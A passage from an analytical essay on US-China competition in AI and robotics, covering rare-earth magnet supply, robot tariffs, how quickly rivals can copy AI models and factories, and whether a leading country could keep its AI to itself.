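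But on the same assumption, Tesla's planned million robots a year would take 3,000 tonnes, about half of what China now sells to the United States. Ten million robots a year would take 30,000 tonnes, nearly five times those sales. MiningMX reports that analysts think Western alternatives are still years away.

Stockpiles would help less than they do in an ordinary industry. A stockpile equal to two years of present use would last only 15 months if the industry doubled every year, and doubling the stockpile would add eight months. Before it ran out, the buyer would need its own supply or motors that use other materials. AI might design such motors quickly, but someone would still have to build the factories to make them.

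Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer expect dependence on China to grow if it becomes the main supplier of AI-controlled robots. They think this dependence could exceed the world's earlier dependence on Chinese solar panels or 5G equipment, because robots could do physical work in every industry. But a robot keeps working after its maker stops selling new ones, at least until it needs a part or a software update. Customers would be most exposed if they needed a new batch of robots every few months to keep growing.

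### Tariffs on robots and on allies

The United States has no special tariff on robots yet. On 28 October 2026, President Trump signed a proclamation stating that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). The proclamation orders 180 days of trade talks and allows tariffs or quotas later.

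American robot-making is weakest further up the supply chain. Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the technology company Novanta, is most worried about sensors, actuators and precision gears, according to 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). Sun finds that American companies make everyday machine tools but import many of the most precise ones. Sun could not confirm any American volume producer of the grinders that finish small gears. Without these grinders, a country would struggle to make reducers even if it had the designs.

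A separate proposal would tax almost all goods. On 25 November the Office of the US Trade Representative found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdens American commerce, and it published a report on each (USTR, 2026). The 14 include China, but also Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which are part of the allied count. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) gives the proposed ceilings as 15% for those three and 20% for China. China's tariff would be added to duties of about 25% from Trump's first term, and would rise to 40% if the truce fails. The new tariffs can't start until after a hearing on 25 January.

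The US already charges a 12.5% duty on goods from South Korea, an ally, under an earlier finding on forced labour, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). Under that ceiling, the new proposal would add at most 2.5 percentage points.

If a 15% duty applied to robot arms, a complete robot cell would cost only about 5% more, because the arm is less than half of the cost. That would hardly slow an investment boom. The duty might persuade suppliers to build in the United States, and FANUC, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have all announced investments to expand production there. The tariffs may do more political than economic harm. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings*, argues that they will hurt American efforts to address global excess capacity. They also make it harder to assume that the allies would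 pool their factories when the United States asked.

### How fast can a rival copy each advantage?

An AI model is a file, and one with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) would take up about a terabyte at one byte each. A thief who had broken into the right computer could send it over a fast office connection in a little over two hours. The thief's country would still need enough chips to run the model, and would begin to fall behind again as soon as the leader improved its own.

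A rival can also learn without stealing the file. It can pay for access to a model, collect the answers and train its own model to imitate them. Davidson notes that even an announcement can help. When OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing used for each answer. He thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them.

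Physical products are easier to inspect than to reproduce. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to stop a rival from buying a robot and taking it apart. The rival would then know the shape of every gear, but not necessarily how to harden the steel or which grinder settings give the right finish.

| What the rival copies | How | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A finished model | Stealing the file | Hours, once inside the system |
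| A model's abilities | Imitating its outputs and methods | 4 to 14 months, the range of the Chinese lag since 2023 |
| A robot factory | Building or refitting a plant | 6 to 24 months |
| A supply of magnets | Opening mines, refineries and magnet plants | Several years |
| A power system the size of China's | Building it at 5% growth a year | About 19 years from the American level |

The table supports the view that countries can catch up faster in AI than in industry, at least before a takeoff. Copying one robot factory takes about as long as copying a new AI model, but a country needs thousands of different plants. The times in the last two rows would shrink in a takeoff. If the American power supply doubled every year, it would reach China's present size in 16 months instead of 19 years. China's supply would also have grown by then, but 16 months is not very different from the time it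 takes to copy a model.

Buying is the fastest way to copy a factory, as China showed by importing robots from Japan. Schmidt and Xu suggest that the United States could now learn the same way, through joint ventures with Chinese companies and "reverse tech transfer", in which Chinese partners would teach Americans how to manufacture. But a Chinese government that expected a physical takeoff would probably refuse to allow this.

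### Could the leader keep its AI to itself?

A country that leads in AI doesn't have to let its AI spread. It could keep its best models for domestic use, guard its research as closely as a weapons programme and refuse to sell chips to rivals. It might also instruct its AI not to help foreign companies copy new technology. Davidson raises this possibility but leaves it open.

A country that sells AI services can run the model on its own computers and cut off a customer at any time, which is harder to do once it has sold a machine such as a gear grinder. But after a cutoff, the customer would still have its factory, its trained workers and the robots it had already made, and could carry on with a somewhat worse model.

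Davidson points out that a ban on foreign sales of AI would cost American AI companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. The United States would also lose access to the foreign factories that make trade attractive. But an AI that directs robot production in Germany has to show German engineers how to make the robots, and the leading country would pass on more of this knowledge as it used more foreign industry.

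Davidson also considers a leader that cuts off all trade. In one of his examples, every country's output falls to a third, so the leader keeps its share of the world economy. An economy that doubled once a year would need 19 months to recover, and one that doubled every week would need 11 days. The delay from isolation is therefore longest at the start and shrinks as the loop speeds up.

But the losses might not be equal. If the American side fell to a third of its former output and China only to half, China would gain 0.6 of a doubling on the American side, or about seven months at one doubling a year. That would cancel most of an eight-month American lead in AI. China makes more of its own machines, magnets and metals, so it could plausibly lose less at first. Advanced chips would be its main weakness, and its losses there might grow as its old chips fell behind newer ones.

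Some evidence suggests that partial restriction works. Ahmed attributed the recent gap in AI partly to American restrictions. But the gap, estimated at up to nine months, is close to its average since 2023, so the effect of the restrictions may be small or may not have appeared yet.

Davidson concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls, though he is less sure of this than of any other part of his argument. If the United States shared AI with its allies but not with China, it would keep access to Japanese robots and German machine tools. However, China's spies would have more places to look, and every country in the group would have to turn down Chinese customers, magnets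 and money.
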